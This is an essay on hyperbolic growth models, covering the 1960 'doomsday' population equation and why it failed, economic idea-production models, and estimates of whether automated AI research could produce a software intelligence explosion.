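In Yudkowsky's series, doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into 4 years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five are unaffected and together take 3.875 years. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, takes a month, as does every later one. Doublings 6 through 50 therefore take 3.75 years, and all 50 take about 7.6 years instead of just under 4. From the sixth doubling on, growth is exponential, by a factor of 4,096 a year.

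| Shortest possible doubling | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 day | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 month | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 27 |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 20 | 100 |

A minimum time per improvement limits how fast A can grow but not how large it can become. It can therefore remove a model's vertical asymptote without requiring an estimate of the maximum possible computing power or intelligence.

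Each improvement surely takes some minimum time, if only because signals take time to cross a machine. But the table shows that the length of this minimum matters much more than whether there is one. With a minimum of one day, 50 doublings (a quadrillionfold increase) take only about five weeks longer than with no minimum. With a minimum of six months, they take 23 years longer.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. His examples cover a huge range:

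- Decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that chipmakers use to print their most advanced chips.
- Months to design a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI model learns from large amounts of data.
- Seconds to design a better scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work.

Fast loops don't necessarily avoid this limit. An AI agent could rewrite its own scaffold every few seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the improvements will probably run out quickly. To keep improving, the agent needs a better model, which means waiting for a slower loop. Ord makes a similar point about a proposal from the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in which each generation of AI makes the next one slightly quicker to train. This shortens the loop for a while, but he expects the training time to reach a minimum.

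This is an engineering judgement, and the theorem doesn't prove it. The list also doesn't show the minimum time an improvement must take. AI systems might shorten the months-long loops to days, or gain much more from the short ones than Ord expects.

### Generation time and doubling time

In the example with the floor, each turn of the loop doubled A, so the generation time and the doubling time were the same, but they can differ. Ord defines the doubling time for each turn as the generation time divided by the number of doublings in that turn. A two-second loop that quadruples A therefore has the same doubling time as a one-second loop that doubles it.

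The doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays fixed. Suppose each turn takes a month and successive turns multiply A by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time then halves every month. After six months A has doubled 63 times, but there is no blow-up date, because A stays finite when each month contains only one turn. On a hyperbola with p = 2, the doubling time halves with every doubling of A, which is a much stronger condition than halving every month.

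A minimum generation time therefore guarantees only that A stays finite. How A grows afterwards depends on the gain per turn. If each turn adds a fixed amount, A eventually grows linearly. If each turn multiplies A by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. If the factor keeps growing, as in the monthly example, growth stays super-exponential.

For the same reason, rising growth rates don't prove that growth is hyperbolic. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in a year and eventually outgrows every exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Without strong assumptions about the form of f(A), data from a finite period can't confirm or rule out a blow-up.

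Noisy data make this even harder. Kendiukhov added random fluctuations to a hyperbolic model that otherwise reaches infinity after 25 periods. In some simulations, the model had not reached infinity after 200 periods, and larger fluctuations made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

The generation time might be easier to observe. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for the later stage where models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Governments could then distinguish a company whose training runs were getting 10% shorter each time from one whose models were improving just as fast on a fixed schedule.

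### Four phases

Putting a floor and a ceiling together, Ord describes four phases that an intelligence explosion might go through:

1. Human researchers do all the work, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the research and shorten the loop. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines.
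4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Only the second phase could look like a hyperbola, and probably not all of it. The growth rate has to stop rising by the end of the phase, so Ord expects its rise to slow before then. The shapes of the other phases also depend on his assumption that each turn of the loop multiplies A by a constant factor. With a different pattern of gains, the change when the loop stops getting shorter might still be visible.

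On this view, a hyperbolic model can still be accurate over a limited interval, and Kendiukhov defends such models on the same grounds. The interval's length depends on the floor. In Yudkowsky's series, the hyperbola is exact for five doublings (a 32-fold increase) with a one-month floor, and for ten (a 1,024-fold increase) with a one-day floor. The length also depends on how accurate the continuous approximation is. In the earlier comparison, the version with ten loops a year was 10% below the hyperbola halfway to the blow-up date, but 57% below it with a tenth of a year left.

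Ord thinks self-improving AI could be dangerous even without a vertical asymptote. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but he took the possibility seriously. He also argues that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI systems made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Society would have a tenth of the time to notice and respond to each new capability. A company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

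## The hyperbolic model of human population and why it stopped fitting

In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Mora and Amiot, fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

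Population growth began to slow more than 50 years before the model failed, while the curve was still giving reasonable values. It slowed because people were having fewer children, not because the world had run out of food or space.

### The equation of 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues begin with an imaginary population in paradise, with unlimited food and no predators. Growth per head is constant there, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually make this more realistic by letting growth per head fall as numbers rise, since a crowded population competes for food. The result is the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

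People can communicate, and von Foerster and colleagues argue that this could reverse the effect. Fruit flies compete with each other, but people can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at the game, so growth per head could rise with numbers:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, a is growth per head per year, and a₀ and k are constants estimated from data. Multiplying a by N gives the total growth, dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). This is the usual growth equation with exponent p = 1 + 1/k.

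A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. The three researchers left out any that seemed to be copies of others, and chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. Since k is 0.99, p is about 2.01, which is practically the simplest hyperbola. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

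The blow-up date had a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so the data could not determine the exact day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper playfully claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the blow-up date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the curve reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

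The paper's closing pages are about population control. Pessimists of the time expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." To avoid this, people would have to regulate their own numbers with a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. They thought the target level mattered less than finding a way to hold it. In 1960, holding the population steady meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

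### Ahead of the curve until 1993

The table compares the population the equation predicts with the actual population in the middle of each year. The last column shows how fast the population would have to grow to stay on the curve.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth required by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
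| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 3.6% |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 6.4% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 268% |

The actual figures up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), which gives the date the population reached each billion. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations data.

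For three decades the equation underestimated the world's population. In 1974 the actual population was 12% above its prediction, and in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), a news summary, the equation was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s. It appeared in textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963, and in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971.

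The curve overtook the real population in about 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy that same year. The curve passed 8.3 billion in 2004, 22 years before the real population reached that number.

Hyperbolic growth ended well before 1993. It requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but by Johansen and Sornette's figures, the population's growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. The rate had been falling for more than 20 years when the curve caught up with the actual population. *Doomsday* seemed accurate during those years partly because the population had started them well above the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s and adds that demographers then marginalized the equation. Tests of a hyperbolic model should include growth rates as well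 as totals, because the totals can stay close to the curve for decades after the mechanism has stopped working.

### How seriously the authors meant it

The anniversary revived an argument about whether the paper was meant as a forecast. *Science*, which had published the paper, marked the occasion with an article by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's forgotten modelling innovation, along with its early successes and eventual failure, but thinks he misses the joke. Rocha recalls from their conversations that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a complex system will keep following the same rules. The paper was also meant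 to persuade people to curb population growth before the limits of a finite planet did.

MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less sure what von Foerster intended. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician and never broke character, defending the paper earnestly in the letters pages of *Science*. His archive shows that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was itself a joke. An early draft of the paper had humanity "choke" to death, which is less funny than the final wording, in which people are squeezed to death.

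The text mostly supports Rocha. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, and its last section is about how to prevent that. But the passage about Charlemagne and Napoleon would be an odd way to argue that past data can't predict a complex system, since it presents the date as something that better data had steadily pinned down. The most natural reading is that the authors took the acceleration seriously and meant the infinity as a warning. On that reading, the failed date is little evidence against them. The curve would still have misled anyone who used it to plan for 2020, when it implied more than 25 billion people (Newkey-Burden, 2026, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*).

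### More people, more ideas, more food

The coalition argument gives a reason for growth to speed up but is vague about what the coalition does. Kremer's 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes this specific with the two assumptions described earlier, that more people have more ideas and that better technology feeds more people.

The first assumption depends on a special property of ideas. If one farmer uses a plough, nobody else can use that plough, but everyone can use the idea of ploughing. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast. With A now standing for the level of technology and g for a constant,

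dA/dt = gAN

The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so output rises less than in proportion to the number of people working it. Kremer writes output as AN^α, where α is between 0 and 1, which makes output per person AN^(α − 1). If people have more than they need to subsist, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Output per person therefore stays at a subsistence level, s, and

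N = (A/s)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is 1/2, for example, doubling the level of technology makes room for four times as many people. The percentage growth of N is always 1/(1 − α) times that of A, and the percentage growth of A is gN. Putting these together gives

dN/dt = (g/(1 − α)) N²

which is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. The model contains a finite resource, since the amount of land never changes, but it still has a blow-up date. Fixed land can't stop population growth if technology can make it yield any amount of food.

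Kremer tested the model in two ways. He first compared the population growth rate with population size from one million BC to 1990. The two rose roughly in proportion, as the equation requires, until the last few decades. He then used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World, so ideas could no longer travel between them. The model implies that the larger regions would progress faster. When Europeans re-established contact after 1500, the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

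The second test is more persuasive about the mechanism, because many kinds of accelerating growth would pass the first. But the second test has only a few data points, and the regions differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate. In the first test, a smooth curve may fit the population data well partly because earlier researchers had already smoothed them. Johansen and Sornette point out that all population figures for past centuries come from some sort of statistical regression model.

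Other models reach nearly the same equation. The physicist Victor Yakovenko combines knowledge, technology and living standards into one quantity, F, which sets the percentage growth rate of population. F itself grows in proportion to both F and N. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, shows that the two equations reduce to

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

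where T and C are constants. While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once it is large, the second term takes over and growth is nearly hyperbolic.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same form as an approximation. It starts with growth per head proportional to e^(KN), with K a positive constant, and replaces this with 1 + KN, which is accurate while KN is small. KN stops being small as the blow-up date approaches, so the hyperbola is no longer a good approximation there. The full equation still reaches infinity, and does so sooner, because e^(KN) is larger than 1 + KN.

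Johansen and Sornette start from the logistic equation, which puts a ceiling on population, and let people raise that ceiling by farming, burning fossil fuels, developing vaccines and so on. If the ceiling is proportional to N^δ, where N is the population and δ is above 1, it rises faster than the population can fill it. The equation then approaches dN/dt = rN^(1 + δ), where r is a constant, and the population goes to infinity in a finite time. A ceiling prevents this only if there is some level above which nobody can raise it.

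### Later fits and later dates

By the time Johansen and Sornette published their fits in 2001, population was clearly not going to follow the 1960 curve. They used UN estimates from year 0 to 1998 and let the growth exponent vary. Their simplest model gave an exponent of about 1.5 and a blow-up date of 2078. Adding oscillations that get faster as the blow-up date approaches moved that date to 2056 and reduced the errors to about a quarter of their previous size.

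To test how much the result depended on particular data points, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them missing a few points at the beginning or end. Seven versions produced a date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years, with p about 1.7. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a significantly different result. World output and several stock-market indices yielded similar dates to the seven.

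That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the curve with oscillations has seven adjustable numbers and is fitted to few data points. Fits that instead fixed the blow-up date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the recent acceleration.

Johansen and Sornette knew that growth had been slowing since 1970. They compared this to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In theory the wobbling becomes infinitely fast, but friction stops it slightly earlier. The slowdown began about 80 years before their blow-up date, or 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so they took it as a sign that humanity was already entering a transition. This is a fair description of the long view, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because either faster or slower growth can count as evidence for the approaching singularity.

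Other researchers found different dates for the blow-up. *Hominid evolution* (2010) puts it at about 2040, and its curve fits the data before 2000 well. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses world economic output since 10,000 BCE instead of population. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible dates, with a median of 2047. Recent economic growth has been slower than the model predicts, and Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model is missing something, such as the natural resources that growth uses up.

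Yakovenko's re-examination is the most useful of these because it checks when population growth was hyperbolic. Yakovenko plots 1/N against time, which should give a falling straight line if growth is hyperbolic with p = 2. The points lie close to a straight line from about 1700 to 2000, and that line reaches zero in 2030. The line does not fit earlier dates. Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, taking about 2,800 years to rise by a factor of 2.7, and growth then sped up gradually. Around 1700, the number of people added each year suddenly rose about fourfold. Yakovenko attributes this jump to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels.

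The curve that fits the data before 1700 also blows up, but in the year 3130. This makes the claim about Elizabeth I hard to believe. On Yakovenko's data, a forecaster of her time with the right kind of equation would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, because its constants were about to change. That change also weakens the idea that one unchanging feedback between people and ideas explains all of history.

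After 2000 the points leave the straight line, and 1/N no longer heads for zero. To describe this, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics:

N = 263 billion / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, this is almost the same as the hyperbola. Close to 2030, the added 32² keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

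This forecast already looks too low. For the middle of 2026, the formula gives growth of about 0.3% a year, while Statistics Times puts it at 0.83%. The UN's population figures passed 8.23 billion in 2025. Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but at 0.83% growth even those would have reached the forecast maximum by about the start of 2026.

The data before 2000 gave no reason to expect a symmetrical peak. In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza had modified the same hyperbola so that the population levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects this formula because it puts the fastest growth, in people added per year, at the blow-up date of 2030, but the actual maximum came decades earlier. Kapitza's and Yakovenko's formulas both match the hyperbola in the distant past, and they differ only in how their inventors assumed hyperbolic growth would end.

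### What ended the fit

At least three limits could have stopped the population from following the hyperbola. People often group them together as "finite resources", although only one of them sets a maximum population size.

The first limit is the biological maximum on reproduction, which caps the growth rate at any population size. If nobody ever died and every woman and girl had a baby every year, the population would still grow by only about 50% a year. The 1960 equation requires faster growth than this by the end of 2024, when it predicts a population of about 96 billion.

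A more realistic maximum is about 4% a year, the rate at which the Hutterites, a North American religious community with exceptionally large families, grew in the early twentieth century. The curve's growth rate passes 4% in early 2002, at 7.5 billion people. This limit works like the floor on generation time in Ord's model, since people need years to grow up before they can have children. If the world had followed the curve until 2002 and then grown at 4%, its population would have increased exponentially, without a blow-up, to about 20 billion on 13 November 2026.

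Most people who object to infinite population have in mind a ceiling on the number of people. The most generous ceiling is standing room, and with the land area given in *Doomsday*, the curve reaches one person per square metre of land only about 11 hours before the blow-up. Food would run short far earlier, though nobody can say exactly when, because the amount of food depends on technology. If such a ceiling had ended the fit, hunger and disease should have raised death rates as the population approached it, but death rates fell. The population was about 3.7 billion when growth peaked and has since more than doubled, so it was not close to the ceiling in 1970.

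The hyperbolic model stopped fitting because women began having fewer children, from an average of about five each in the 1960s to slightly more than two today. This decline is part of what demographers call the demographic transition. A poor agricultural society typically has high birth and death rates, so its population grows slowly. Medicine, sanitation and better food bring death rates down first. For a few decades births far outnumber deaths, and the population grows very fast. Then birth rates fall too, as more children survive, more women go to school and work for wages, and couples get access to contraception.

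The world as a whole was in the fast-growing stage when *Doomsday* appeared. The growth that kept the population "ahead of schedule" until the late 1980s came largely from death rates falling before birth rates did. A society can go through that change only once, so the growth was probably a poor sign for the equation.

The Malthusian assumption in Kremer's model no longer holds. More people may still have more ideas, and better technology still produces more food, but people no longer respond to higher incomes by having more children. Kremer allowed for this in an extended version of the model, in which population growth first rises with income and then falls, so it slows without any shortage.

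Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is right about the equation, whose constants never change, but slightly unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for people to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his coauthors do seem to have expected this to take deliberate control. They mention proposals for legislation and heavy taxes on large families, and describe the task as extraordinarily difficult. Some governments did use coercion, most notoriously China's, but birth rates also fell in countries that never did.

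At least one reader saw this possibility immediately. Among the few letters from the public in von Foerster's files, MacEachern found one from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time* in November 1960. She was pregnant again in middle age and did not want to be. If women could have only the children they wished for, she wrote, the problem of overpopulation "would soon be regulated", a forecast that has proved much more accurate than the equation's. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

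The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, the cut that von Foerster and colleagues asked for. Population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and past growth left the world with many young adults. The latest UN projections, published in July 2024, show population rising to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) still cited that peak this July. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a separate projection of 10.6 billion in 2092.

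These projections could easily be wrong too. The UN (2024) figure for 2100 was 700 million lower than its figure from a decade earlier. But the projections use separate estimates of births and deaths in each country, so they can reflect a change in family size directly, whereas a curve fitted to the world total reflects it only after the total has begun to depart from its earlier trend. Public worry has also shifted, as DeGeurin (2026) describes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, and demographers in dozens of countries are now more concerned about too few births than too many.

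### What the slowdown did to the economy

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (also released as audio by the SSC Podcast, 2019) that if population growth drives technology, a slowdown in one should eventually show up in the other. He credits most of the essay's good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and labels the essay "Very speculative".

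Alexander argues that for most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, roughly following a hyperbola. More wealth meant more people and therefore more inventors, as in Kremer's model. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped getting shorter. People were still getting richer, but they weren't using the money to have larger families, so wealth no longer produced more inventors as it had before. Alexander suggests that AI could restore this feedback loop, because if machines can do research, money can buy more researchers regardless of the birth rate.

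This explains well why the economy and the population stopped growing hyperbolically in the same era, and how both could do so without hitting a ceiling. But falling birth rates can't have slowed invention in the 1960s or 1970s, because someone born in 1970 would not have started doing research until the 1990s. The number of working scientists kept rising quickly for decades after 1960, because governments and companies hired a growing share of the population as researchers.

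## Whether progress can still explode with a fixed number of people or computers

Whether progress can explode with a fixed number of people or computers depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, compared with how much extra research each new idea makes possible. The objection from finite resources can also be raised about AI researchers, since they would run on a finite number of computers, but neither a fixed population nor a fixed stock of computers determines the answer by itself.

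### Jones's growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this in 1995, to explain why rich countries had employed more and more scientists for decades without growing any faster. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the research input (the effective number of researchers) and δ is a constant that sets their productivity.

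The exponent λ measures duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 1/2, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

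(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ/A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, that percentage halves by the time technology has doubled, and if β is 3, it falls to an eighth. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) cites a β of about 3, with λ at 1, from case studies by Jones, Nicholas Bloom and other economists.

### When people do the research

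The table shows the equation's results for different assumptions about L. In every row, λ is 1, and technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year.

| Number of researchers | β | Technology after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 3 | 1.43 | 1.59 | approaches a ceiling of 1.59 |
| Fixed | 3 | 1.59 | 3.14 | grows as the cube root of time |
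| Grows by 1% a year | 3 | 1.83 | 40.4 | exponential, 0.33% a year |
| Proportional to technology | 3 | 1.73 | 4.58 | grows as the square root of time |
| Proportional to technology | 0.5 | 4 | none | infinite after 200 years |

With a fixed number of researchers, technology keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly. It grows as t^(1/β), or the cube root of time when β is 3. In that case, the first doubling takes 233 years, and each later one takes eight times as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the starting level takes 33,300 years.

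Technology can keep growing exponentially if the workforce grows. Its percentage growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of the workforce. In the third row, adding 1% more researchers every year sustains technology growth of only a third of 1% a year.

Hyperbolic growth requires L to depend on A. If the two are proportional, the right-hand side of Jones's equation becomes a constant times A^(1+λ−β), so the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β. With β at 3, each advance brings in fewer researchers than the next advance requires, and growth is slower than exponential despite the feedback. In Kremer's model, L can respond more strongly to A. If L rises with the square of A, as in the earlier example, growth is still hyperbolic for any β below 2.

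A shrinking population, unlike a small but constant one, can make only limited technological progress. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future generations will do only as much research as today's workforce would do in a century. Technology therefore levels off at 1.59, the level that a constant workforce reaches after 100 years. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". Even if ideas never got harder to find, a population shrinking at that rate would raise technology only 2.7-fold.

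Jones takes the possibility seriously because women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. When the model lets people choose how many children to have, even an ideal government may fail to prevent an empty planet if it waits too long to act. So technology in Jones's model can grow without limit even if the number of people is finite, but it has a ceiling if the total amount of research is finite, unless ideas get easier to find.

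### When computers do the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher can. Let C be the stock of computing power, which stays fixed, and let A be software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI research labour that each unit of computing power supports. Then

L = C × A

Better software gets more researchers out of the same computers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

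dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, this can produce hyperbolic growth even though the hardware never changes. The growth exponent is again 1 + λ − β, so efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ exceeds β. The amount of hardware affects only the constant multiplier in the growth equation. With λ at 1, a laboratory with a thousandth of the computers would still reach infinite efficiency, but it would take a thousand times as long.

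Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in 1.5 months. The following one takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of eight months.

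Suppose instead that the number of papers needed for each doubling triples, from 2 to 6 to 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so growth keeps slowing. The boundary between explosive and slowing growth is where the number of papers doubles each time. This exactly cancels the doubling of the workforce, so growth is exponential.

In the explosive version, efficiency goes to infinity while the number of chips stays the same. The computing power each researcher needs must therefore fall to zero, which can't happen. Suppose an AI researcher starts by using 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain. After 50 doublings of efficiency, it would have to do the same work with about one operation a second.

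A reader commenting online on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compared software that does AI research on fixed hardware to the circuits that multiply numbers on a chip. Engineers have improved these circuits a great deal, but any given manufacturing process has a best possible multiplier, and progress has to level off as designs approach it. The software has a limit too. Eth and Davidson agree, and point out that a finite machine can run only a finite number of different programs. β can't stay constant near the best program, because further improvements become impossible.

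Ord adds that this model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not really of intelligence. AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

### The objection that improvements get harder

Sceptics have long argued that self-improvement should run into diminishing returns. Hanson raised the point in 1998 in response to Vinge, the computer scientist Edward Felten made a similar case in 2018, and it is one of Thorstad's main arguments against the singularity. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A better machine will be better at finding improvements, but the remaining ones will be harder to find, and the machine's ability may not keep up with the difficulty.

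Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion. They are replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that if machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, because β already measures how quickly improvements get harder. Even in the explosive version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic has to show that β is at least as large as λ.

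The history of computer chips is a good test, since sceptics often cite it. Bloom, Jones and their colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) took around 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before, a mild case of ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 1, this makes β about 0.2. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, diminishing returns on that scale would have been far too weak to prevent hyperbolic growth.

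For the economy as a whole, β is about 3, and the sceptics' argument works. So whether progress can still explode depends on which kind of research AI systems would speed up. A better version of the objection is that β could be low today and rise later. Past data can't rule this out, and for software on fixed hardware it must happen eventually.

### Estimates for software

Most studies estimate the ratio λ/β, known as the return to research. If it is above 1, the software loop blows up. Studies can estimate the ratio without measuring λ and β separately because, when progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, the ratio is 2.

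Eth and Davidson collected the following central estimates, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI. The last column shows how the length of each doubling would change if AI did all the research and λ were 1.

| Field | λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
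| Learning from trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 41% shorter |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. Its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even here the ratio could be above or below 1. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on the subject, which doesn't account for how good those researchers were. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It compares a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

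Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these numbers leave out. Techniques applied after a model's main training might double the ratio, and new capabilities, which don't show up as efficiency, might double it again. This gives Eth and Davidson a range of 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year for running experiments and for finding easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. Because that growth would stop with hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments affect the estimate at least as much as the measurements do, and the final range extends well to both sides of the threshold.

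More recent data haven't narrowed it much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. They also list other estimates, from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in research effort, these would give ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that hyperbolic growth in software is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive, and this still seems right.

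Progress can still be fast when the ratio is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They estimate the recent pace at very roughly 64-fold a year, including gains from new hardware.

### Experiments need computers too

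The equation L = C × A treats research as pure thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and a fixed stock of computers limits how many tests they can run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments. The result depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and progress still explodes whenever λ exceeds β.

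If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits research effort. Suppose σ is 1/2, and the two inputs start out equal and equally important. An unlimited number of AI researchers could then at most double the total research effort. From that point the equation behaves as it does for a fixed number of people, and as long as β is above 0, efficiency grows more and more slowly. A blow-up would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case a fixed team of humans could produce an explosion without AI.

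Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

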